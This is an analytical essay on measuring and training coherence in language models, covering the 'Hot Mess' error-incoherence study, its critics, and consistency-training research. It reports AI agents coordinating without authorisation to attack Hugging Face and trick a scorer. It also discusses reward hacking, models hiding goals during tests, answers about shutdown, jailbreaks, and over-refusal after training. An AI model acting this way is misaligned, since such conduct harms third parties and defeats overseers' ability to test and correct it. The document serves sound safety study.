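With pass-or-fail results, error incoherence is the chance that a failed test would pass on a second attempt. The erratic model fails no more often than the last model in the table, but their scores are at opposite ends of the scale. The two consistent models have the same score, although one fails eight times as often as the other. Error incoherence can't detect preference cycles, because a model whose answers form a cycle may still repeat them exactly in every run.

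For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly asked the leading models to give a probability for each answer, and measured error as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct one. Suppose there are two possible answers. A model that gives the correct one a probability of 90% in half its runs and 10% in the other half has an average error of 1.20, of which 0.51 is variance, so its error incoherence is 42%. A model that gives each answer 50% in every run has an error of 0.69, all of it bias, so its error incoherence is 0%. That end of the scale is supposed to resemble pursuit of a wrong goal, but this model's answers consistently express uncertainty.

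### Longer reasoning and more actions

The experiments used three leading models from the summer of 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini) and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The models answered science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, and safety questions on topics such as self-preservation and changes to their training. They also attempted 500 software problems from SWE-bench.

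Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how much reasoning the models did on average, or by how many actions they took, and divided them into equal groups. Across all the main tasks and models, errors were more incoherent in the groups with longer reasoning or more actions. On the software problems, o3-mini's error incoherence started lowest and rose fastest, while o4-mini's started higher and rose more slowly. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of every size had almost the same error incoherence at a given reasoning length, even though the larger ones were more accurate.

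When asked one safety question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt. A tester who asked only once could have concluded either that the model resisted disconnection or accepted it. The researchers chose this question because it was among the most variable, so it isn't typical, but it shows the danger of testing a model's attitude to shutdown with a single sample.

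More mistakes don't automatically mean higher error incoherence, although some commenters found the overall trend unsurprising because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. On a single unit test, error incoherence equals the pass rate, so a test too hard for the model to ever pass scores 0. Error incoherence rises with task length only if a larger share of the failures on longer tasks would disappear on a second attempt.

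Difficult questions might produce both long reasoning and erratic errors, so it is less clear that the reasoning causes the errors. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split each question's runs at the median length. The longer runs had much higher error incoherence than the shorter ones, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

Another critic argued that even this comparison is inconclusive, because a question might have only one wrong answer that a model can justify briefly but several that it can justify at length. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of both its short and its long runs. Its wrong answers are always B in the short runs but are split evenly between B, C and D in the long ones. Measured with squared error, error incoherence is 60% for the short runs and 73% for the long ones. The difference would come from the question and wouldn't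 show that the model became more confused as it went on.

The best evidence on whether longer reasoning causes incoherent errors comes from changing the amount of reasoning directly. Giving models a larger reasoning budget raised accuracy and slightly reduced error incoherence, except for Claude Sonnet 4. Long reasoning could therefore be a symptom of confusion rather than its cause. It would still be a useful warning sign for someone monitoring an agent, but cutting the reasoning short might not help.

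### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues also compared models of different sizes on the same questions, and the direction of the trend depended on the task.

| Models | Task | Error incoherence as size increases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, up to 32 billion parameters | Easiest MMLU questions | Falls |
| Qwen3, up to 32 billion parameters | Hardest MMLU questions | Level or rising, with a lot of noise |
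| Gemma 3 | Hardest MMLU questions | Rises |
| Llama 3 | Hardest MMLU questions | No rise |
| Small networks trained to imitate an optimiser, 47,000 to 5 million parameters | Reaching the lowest point of a surface | Rises |

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of questions. As model size increased, bias fell at about the same rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones, so it made up a larger share of the remaining error there. Across the Qwen3 results, reasoning length predicted error incoherence better than model size did.

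The small networks tested more directly whether a system learns to pursue a goal reliably. The researchers recorded 20,000 paths taken by an optimiser, a procedure that improves a solution step by step, in this case by moving downhill on a mathematical surface to its lowest point. They trained the networks to predict each next step from the current position, then let them take 2,048 steps on their own from each of 4,096 starting points. As the networks got larger, they finished closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

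RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), objected that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias from a lack of propensity. A network that is too small to follow the path isn't optimizing for a different destination. This is a good objection, because the shrinking bias in this experiment may only show that larger networks are better at the task. The variance also has a different source than in the other tests. The networks always output their most probable next digit, so the same starting point always leads to the same path. Their variance comes from differences between starting points, whereas the language models' variance comes from repeated attempts at the same question.

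RobertM also thought the paper's abstract gave too much prominence to a few exceptions. It stresses that larger models were more incoherent in several settings, but in most comparisons error incoherence fell or stayed level as models grew. For Gemma 3, it fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. One of the paper's researchers replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the three kinds of evidence on size, the set of small networks and a survey of people's opinions, showed a clear rise in incoherence.

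### The 2023 survey

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who later worked on the "Hot Mess" paper, recruited 14 people with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entries in all. Five ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence. No volunteer did both rankings or knew the hypothesis.

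The more intelligent one group of raters ranked an entry, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. This held for living creatures, institutions and machine learning models. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot whose results were suggestive at best.

Part of the problem was that the question asked both how well a single utility function could explain an entity's behaviour and whether the entity undermined itself. These can have different answers. A person who has a job, three children and a garden is harder to describe with one simple goal than a thermostat is, but may not be working against any of their own goals. Sohl-Dickstein raised a related worry, that the behaviour of intelligent creatures may look incoherent because people understand less of it.

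The selection of institutions could also have produced the pattern by itself. An institution may become well known because it is intelligent or because it is coherent. Those that are neither are less likely to be listed, so listed institutions that score low on one quality will tend to score high on the other, even if the two are unrelated among institutions in general.

A negative correlation wouldn't show that more intelligent systems are safer, either. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently would have an effective capability of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% coherently would have an effective capability of 30. One commenter on RobertM's post gave the example of Google, which is probably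 less coherent than when it had ten employees but far more capable.

The survey therefore adds little to the case that larger language models make more erratic errors. The results for the language models themselves are mixed. An early version of the blog post accompanying the paper overstated them, and in the revised post Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent.

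### From erratic errors to industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They don't consider this outcome safe. They add that a model could still consistently pursue a badly chosen training goal, so they want more research on reward hacking.

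One reason to expect erratic failures is that random errors accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them. But consistent errors also accumulate, and can do so faster. For example, someone trying to walk in a straight line might drift 0.1 cm to the left with every step and also sway at random, with a standard deviation of 1 cm per step. The variance of their position grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the squared bias grows in proportion to the square of that number.

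| Steps | Squared bias (cm²) | Variance (cm²) | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% |

A walker who steps at random with a slight bias to the left looks erratic after ten steps, but the drift is obvious after a thousand. Real tasks are more complicated, and in the experiments error incoherence rose with length. However, the coding tasks stopped after an hour or 250 messages. A model with a slight consistent tendency could look erratic over an hour even if it would look purposeful over a month, so the trend may not continue on much longer tasks.

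When the researchers averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini to the same question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. If half of a model's error was variance, averaging 32 answers would cut its error incoherence from 50% to 3%. An agent can't average actions such as payments, but it can check its work before it acts. If developers add such checks, they will remove the erratic failures first, so a larger share of the remaining failures will be consistent.

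The strongest defence of the researchers' interpretation came from a commenter on RobertM's post. Many people who worry about misaligned AI expect a system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its intended goals do. Such a system would competently pursue the wrong goal, so it should fail in the same way each time. A game-playing agent failed in this way when it learned to run to the right, although its developers wanted it to collect a coin. If very capable systems failed erratically, that would be some evidence against the worry. The commenter called the paper's evidence for this extremely weak, which seems about right for experiments on exam questions and short coding tasks.

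### What the score leaves out

RobertM mainly objected to the word "incoherence", which the paper originally used without "error" in front of it. Most readers would take an incoherent AI to be one that can't reason clearly or stick to a plan, and would be reassured that such an AI was unlikely to take over the world. The score doesn't measure either ability. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent, and RobertM wrote that a rock does too.

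One researcher accepted the point about the broken model but said that the score is undefined for a rock until someone specifies what the rock is supposed to do. In another reply, the research team conceded that the term had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They also mentioned two other kinds of coherence that the experiments did not measure: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single run are related. The second matters a great deal for safety, because an agent that picks a different bad plan in every run but follows each one carefully to the end would have high error incoherence and could still do a lot of damage.

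The team then revised the post to clarify that the measure covers only the make-up of the errors. The paper now uses "error-incoherence", but Hägele and colleagues' abstract on the ICLR website still has the older term.

RobertM raised a further objection about models that rarely fail. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error incoherence of almost exactly 1, but RobertM saw no reason to conclude that it wouldn't pursue a harmful goal. One of the researchers replied that this would still be a much better situation, because any unintended goal would at least differ from one run to the next.

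That answer works for an average failure but not for a rare and serious one. Suppose an agent makes a random, harmless mistake in 10% of its runs on each of 1,000 tasks. Its error incoherence is 90%. If it also deletes the company's backups on every run of one additional task, its error incoherence falls only to 89%, because the formula gives every error the same weight, however serious it is.

RobertM also argued that the paper leaves out models that hide their goals. One of the researchers replied that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. But the bias would show up only if the test includes a situation where the model acts on its hidden goal. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will make only ordinary mistakes during the test, and those may well be erratic.

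Variation isn't always a fault. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so a perfect player would look highly erratic if researchers compared its moves with a single correct one, but consistent if they measured its average winnings. Hägele and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by scoring results, such as whether code passes its tests, but the problem would return in negotiation, security and other settings where being unpredictable is an advantage.

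Even where erratic failures are real failures, they may have several causes. Another critic distinguished three ways in which an agent could take a harmful action, and suggested an experiment for separating them:

| What went wrong | How to check |
|---|---|
| The agent lost track of an instruction it received much earlier | Repeat the instruction just before the harmful action and see whether the agent stops |
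| The agent never looked for information that would have revealed the danger | Give it an explicit way to ask for more information and see whether it does |
| The agent had the relevant information and acted anyway | See which failures remain after both changes |

The critic predicted that most of the erratic failures on long tasks would come from agents losing track of their instructions. That would be fairly good news, since developers could fix many of these failures by reminding the agent at the right moment. But the prediction needs to be tested experimentally, because an agent whose values conflict might also act differently from run to run, and a reminder wouldn't resolve the conflict.

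### Many agents in one effort

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The research nonprofit METR sent investigators to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated without authorisation on a shared message board. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, about 1,200 agents communicated on the board despite measures to isolate them, and about 700 took part in the attack.

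The incident is closer to the exception that Hägele and colleagues made for badly chosen training goals than to an operator who gets distracted by poetry. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some agents gave up their own chances of success for the benefit of the group. Several of the group's projects aimed to trick the automated scorer, which resembles reward hacking.

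It would be a mistake to treat the 700 agents as 700 repeated runs that all failed in the same way. If they had been independent, that would be overwhelming evidence of a consistent tendency. But they exchanged about 70,000 messages and files, so an idea that occurred to one agent could spread to the rest. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of independent observations,

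$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. If the correlation between the agents' decisions to join was 0.5, then 700 agents would provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. The real correlation could be higher or lower, but even a small one makes a large difference with so many agents.

Communication may also make a group more consistent than its members. Sohl-Dickstein speculated in 2023 that the internal rules of organisations might let many people pursue a more coherent goal together than they could alone, and that the same might be true of many models. Agents that read each other's messages can correct mistakes and return to a shared plan when one of them departs from it. If so, high error incoherence in single agents would poorly predict what a large group of them will do.

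Researchers could test whether communication makes agents' failures consistent by running a whole group of agents repeatedly in a sealed simulation, counting each group as one run. The agents would be able to exchange messages in only half of the runs. If the isolated agents failed in many different ways while the connected groups kept settling on the same unauthorised project, the consistency would come from the communication, and testing agents one at a time would miss it.

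## Training models to be coherent

Researchers mostly use coherence scores to describe finished models, but developers could also train on them. Training usually needs something from outside the model, such as a correct answer or a person's rating. Developers can detect contradictions between a model's answers without either. If a model gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election and a 50% chance of not winning, developers can tell before the vote that at least one number is wrong.

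Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for a general programme of this kind. They trace several failures of language models, including confident wrong answers, to judging each output separately. The MIT economist Isaiah Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes specific penalties based on representation theorems, which state that behaviour meets certain conditions if and only if some objective would explain it. A developer would generate artificial choice problems, collect the model's answers, calculate how badly they violate the conditions, and add that number to the training loss. If the number reaches zero, some objective fits all the answers, and the developer does not have to specify it. Andrews reports no training experiment of his own.

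### Contradictory probabilities

De Finetti's theorem covers probabilities. Treat each probability a model states as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. The theorem says that the stated probabilities fit a single probability distribution if and only if no set of bets at those prices guarantees the bettor a profit. The penalty is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee:

$$L(p) = \max_{b}\;\min_{\omega}\;\sum_i b_i\bigl(\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega) - p(E_i)\bigr), \qquad \sum_i |b_i| \le 1.$$

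Here $b_i$ is the number of tickets the bettor buys on event $E_i$ (negative if they sell), ω is a possible outcome, and $\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega)$ is 1 if the event happens in that outcome and 0 otherwise.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) calculated this penalty for 15 models that forecast stock returns. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to one or the other, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on the fall and a third on the rise, and sell a third on the combined event. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the bettor keeps (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 1.1 cents.

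The average penalty varied about a hundredfold between models, from 0.002 to 0.199. Models with lower penalties tended to forecast more accurately (rank correlation 0.91). Mentioning something irrelevant in the prompt, such as the user's phone battery being at 70%, raised the penalty for gpt-oss-120b. Asking the model about all 14 events at once nearly removed the contradictions, so it could relate the events when it saw them together. Andrews and Sarkar suggest training on the penalty but didn't try it.

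### Contradictory purchases

Afriat's theorem does the same for choices from a budget. Suppose a model has $10 a day to buy coffee and tea for an office.

| | Coffee | Tea | The model buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 coffees, 4 teas | $10 | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 coffees, 2 teas | $10 | $8 |

On Monday, the model could have bought Tuesday's basket and had $2 left for more drinks, so it seems to prefer Monday's basket. On Tuesday, it could have bought Monday's basket and had $2 left, so it seems to prefer Tuesday's. No utility function that values having more can explain both purchases.

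Economists call the condition that these purchases violate the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference. If a chain of purchases shows that the buyer prefers one basket to another, the buyer must never choose the second when the first costs strictly less. Afriat proved that purchases satisfy this axiom if and only if some continuous utility function, which rises with the amount of each good, makes every purchase the best affordable one. An equivalent test looks for a utility $u_t$ for each basket and a positive number $\lambda_t$ for each day, which converts dollars into utility, such that

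$$u_s - u_t \le \lambda_t\,(\text{cost of basket } s \text{ on day } t - \text{amount spent on day } t).$$

For the office drinks, this requires $u_{\text{Tue}} - u_{\text{Mon}} \le -2\lambda_{\text{Mon}}$ and $u_{\text{Mon}} - u_{\text{Tue}} \le -2\lambda_{\text{Tue}}$. Adding the two inequalities gives zero on the left and a negative number on the right, so they cannot both hold.

To get a penalty, Andrews shrinks the budgets used in the comparisons until the contradiction disappears. At 90% of each budget, the other day's basket still fits within $9, so the contradiction remains. Below 80%, the other day's basket no longer fits on either day, so the choices don't show which basket the model prefers. The efficiency index is therefore 0.8, and the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If the model had bought 3 coffees and 4 teas on Tuesday, that basket would have cost $11 on Monday, which is over the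 $10 budget, so there would be no contradiction and the penalty would be 0.

This penalty doesn't always grow as the contradiction gets worse. If the model had spent all its money on 5 coffees on Tuesday, that basket would have cost only $5 on Monday, but the penalty would still be 0.2, because Monday's basket would still cost $8 on Tuesday. Andrews also discusses indices of how much money a trader could extract from the model. In this example, the total over the two days would rise from $4 to $7. But these indices can jump when the model changes its purchases slightly, which is a drawback for training.

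Models may already be so coherent on simple problems like this one that training has little to improve. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5's average index was above 0.997 with two goods, and he expects harder tests to reveal more incoherence. He also describes a third penalty, for choices under uncertainty that don't all fit one set of probabilities and one utility function.

He stresses that a model could pass all these tests with terrible probabilities and a terrible utility function. A shopping agent that spent every budget on cigarettes, whatever the prices, would have a penalty of 0. He therefore wants developers to use the penalties alongside other training signals.

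### Finding errors without knowing the answers

Researchers first used such contradictions to find mistakes. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, wanted to test systems in areas where people can't judge the answers. Leela Chess Zero plays chess better than any human, but even a beginner knows that rotating a board with no pawns or castling rights doesn't change who is winning. In a few positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed Leela's estimate of the winning chances by up to 69%. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it denied bail to a suspect but granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse.

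A failed check proves that at least one answer is wrong, but Fluri and colleagues point out that passing proves much less, because the model may still make mistakes that the checks don't cover.

They then tried to make GPT-4's forecasts more consistent by telling it to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Large contradictions between its forecasts for an event and for the opposite fell from 10.9% of cases to 2.9%. But large differences between its forecasts for rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and the consistency of its conditional probabilities did not change significantly.

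*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) reports a similar result for a program that generates related questions and adjusts a model's forecasts until they agree. The forecasts improved on the checks the program used, but they didn't improve on other checks or become more accurate. Across different forecasters, however, the more consistent ones were also more accurate, with a correlation above 0.9 on some checks.

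These findings fit together if consistency is partly a by-product of knowledge. A forecaster who understands an election will tend to give probabilities that are consistent with each other, but making a poor forecaster's probabilities consistent doesn't teach the forecaster anything about the election. Andrews cites a 2025 study that supports this explanation. Researchers trained a model on how events turned out, and its forecasts became more consistent even though they hadn't targeted consistency.

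### Training on the betting penalty

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained a language model against a bettor. He fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters on true-or-false facts. In half of the runs, he added a penalty for contradictions between a statement and its negation, and between the same statement in two question formats. On new statements, the median penalty for negations was 0.003 in the runs trained with the added penalty and 0.331 in the others.

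But two of the four runs with the penalty became coherent in useless ways. Dragonevskiy found models that gave every statement a probability of 50%, which involves no contradiction, and models whose confident answers agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth. When he added a second penalty for wrong answers about known facts, eight of ten runs avoided these failures. Average accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% without either penalty.

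The second penalty requires correct answers, so it loses some of the original proposal's appeal. It also worked less reliably on a model with 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs still collapsed. The study is a preprint about small models, but it shows that well-informed and uninformative models can both have a low penalty.

### Training models to ignore flattery and jailbreaks

Developers can also train a model to answer a question the same way whether or not irrelevant text surrounds it. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested this on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, and on jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that the model will answer it.

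The researchers pair each plain prompt with a wrapped version of it. For sycophancy, the wrapped version might add that the user likes answer A, which is wrong. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers the plain prompt, and the researchers then train it to give that answer to the wrapped one. In activation consistency training (ACT), they train the model so that its internal activations on the wrapped prompt match those on the plain prompt, over the text that both prompts end with.

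For jailbreaks, they used only cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one. The table shows results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they trained separately for each problem.

| Measure | Before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeed, ClearHarm test | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Jailbreaks that succeed, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
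| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |
| Questions on which it avoids the user's wrong answer | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy on the same exam without the user's opinion | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

BCT stopped nearly all the ClearHarm jailbreaks, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. Those requests looked harmful, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals than the table suggests. The gain on sycophancy was small for Gemini, which already did well, and larger for the open-weight Gemma 3 27B, which went from 67.8% to 79.5% with BCT.

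This training makes responses stable without making preferences transitive. BCT could teach gpt-oss-20b to repeat the same cyclic Moral Machine choices no matter how much a user flattered it. Conversely, a model could have preferences that are perfectly transitive in every conversation but reverse whenever the user disagrees.

| Training method | What it makes consistent | What can still go wrong |
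|---|---|---|
| De Finetti penalty | Probabilities of related events | The probabilities are wrong, or preferences form cycles |
| Afriat penalty | Purchases at different prices | The model consistently buys harmful things |
| BCT and ACT | Responses with and without irrelevant text | The plain responses are bad or contradict each other |
| Reward based on Ajayi and colleagues' ladders | Choices as one option gradually improves | The model ranks the wrong things highly |

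### What a score means after training

Training on a coherence test can make a model's score weaker evidence that it has settled preferences, because models may learn to pass without having them. Suppose half of all models have settled preferences, and 90% of these pass the test, compared with 10% of the rest. A model that passes then has a 90% chance of having settled preferences. If training raises the pass rates to 99% and 80% respectively, that chance falls to about 55%, even though far more models pass.

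Fluri et al. and Paleka et al. found that improvement on some checks didn't carry over to others, which supports this concern, but they changed prompts and adjusted forecasts rather than training the models. Dragonevskiy did train models, and some of the improvement carried over. His final method reduced contradictions in chains of comparisons not used in training, from an already low 0.0036 in the original model to 0.0015.

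None of these experiments concerned preferences. It is still unknown whether a model trained to avoid cycles in forced choices would also avoid them in choices it has to carry out. Developers who want to keep the score useful could leave whole kinds of test out of training, such as ladders or real tasks. Testing on new questions of the kind used in training would not be enough, since Paleka and colleagues' forecasts improved on such questions.

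### Whether training could harden bad values

The ranking a model ends up with after coherence training may depend on its preferences before training. If a model uses a harmful ranking 60% of the time and a better one 40% of the time, training it to use only one could easily entrench the harmful one. Irpan and colleagues warn that their own method could likewise make a model consistently unsafe if its plain responses were unsafe.

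*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested the danger by applying seven kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT, to 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave. Reward hacking usually decreased, and so did emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model behave badly more widely. Sycophancy usually got worse, with only 12% to 42% of runs reducing it, depending on the method.

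Some of these methods generate several answers, keep the one with the highest score, and train on it. Africa and Mani prove that this selection increases bad behaviour if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad. For example, suppose 40% of a model's answers are sycophantic and these always score higher than the rest. The best of three answers will then be sycophantic 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). If they always score lower, it will be sycophantic only 6% of the time (0.4³).

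But selection may not be the main cause of the changes, because much of the fall in reward hacking and emergent misalignment also occurred when Africa and Mani trained models on the models' own answers without selecting among them. Selection and self-revision did contribute to the rise in sycophancy, so consistency training can strengthen a bad tendency. Africa and Mani didn't test training towards one complete ranking of outcomes.

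Such training could also remove the preference gaps that Thornley proposes for safe shutdown. If developers make his investment agent divide a budget between earnings and running time, its arbitrary choices between short and long runs will sometimes contradict each other. The agent could easily reduce the penalty for these contradictions by settling on an exchange rate, such as $50 for an extra month. It would then have a reason to pay up to $50 to keep running for another month. Nobody has tested whether this happens.

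A penalty for incoherence can still allow imprecise answers. Dragonevskiy proposes letting models state a range of probabilities, such as 30% to 60%, and penalising them only if no coherent set of probabilities fits within the ranges. Developers could similarly let a model say that it has no preference, and penalise only contradictions between its firm preferences. They would also need to give the model a reason to state firm preferences. Otherwise it could avoid every penalty by never choosing, much as some of Dragonevskiy's models did by answering 50%.

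### Whether coherent values are easier to correct

The case for training models to be coherent is that people can only correct values they can find. If a model switches between three preference rankings, an auditor may see a harmful one only occasionally, and fixing it in one test may leave it in place elsewhere. If the model has only one ranking, a harmful one should show up every time. Andrews suggests that once a model passes his tests, researchers could examine which probabilities and utility functions fit its choices, then use the results to change its values, as Mazeika and colleagues propose.

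Andrews's suggestion is plausible but untested. Researchers could make two copies of a model that undervalues some people's lives, train one copy for coherence, and then try to correct both. If the coherent copy needed less training to correct and the correction carried over to more new choices, that would support the suggestion. If it needed more training, or later returned to undervaluing those lives, coherence would have made the fault harder to correct.

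Inspecting a coherent model's values would still take work, because the model can't necessarily describe them, as Yamin and colleagues found with medical decisions. An auditor would have to infer the values from the model's choices, and many different utility functions can fit the same finite set of choices. Even consistent purchases of coffee and tea, for example, wouldn't show how the model weighs a user's money against their safety, so the auditor would have to test that trade-off directly.
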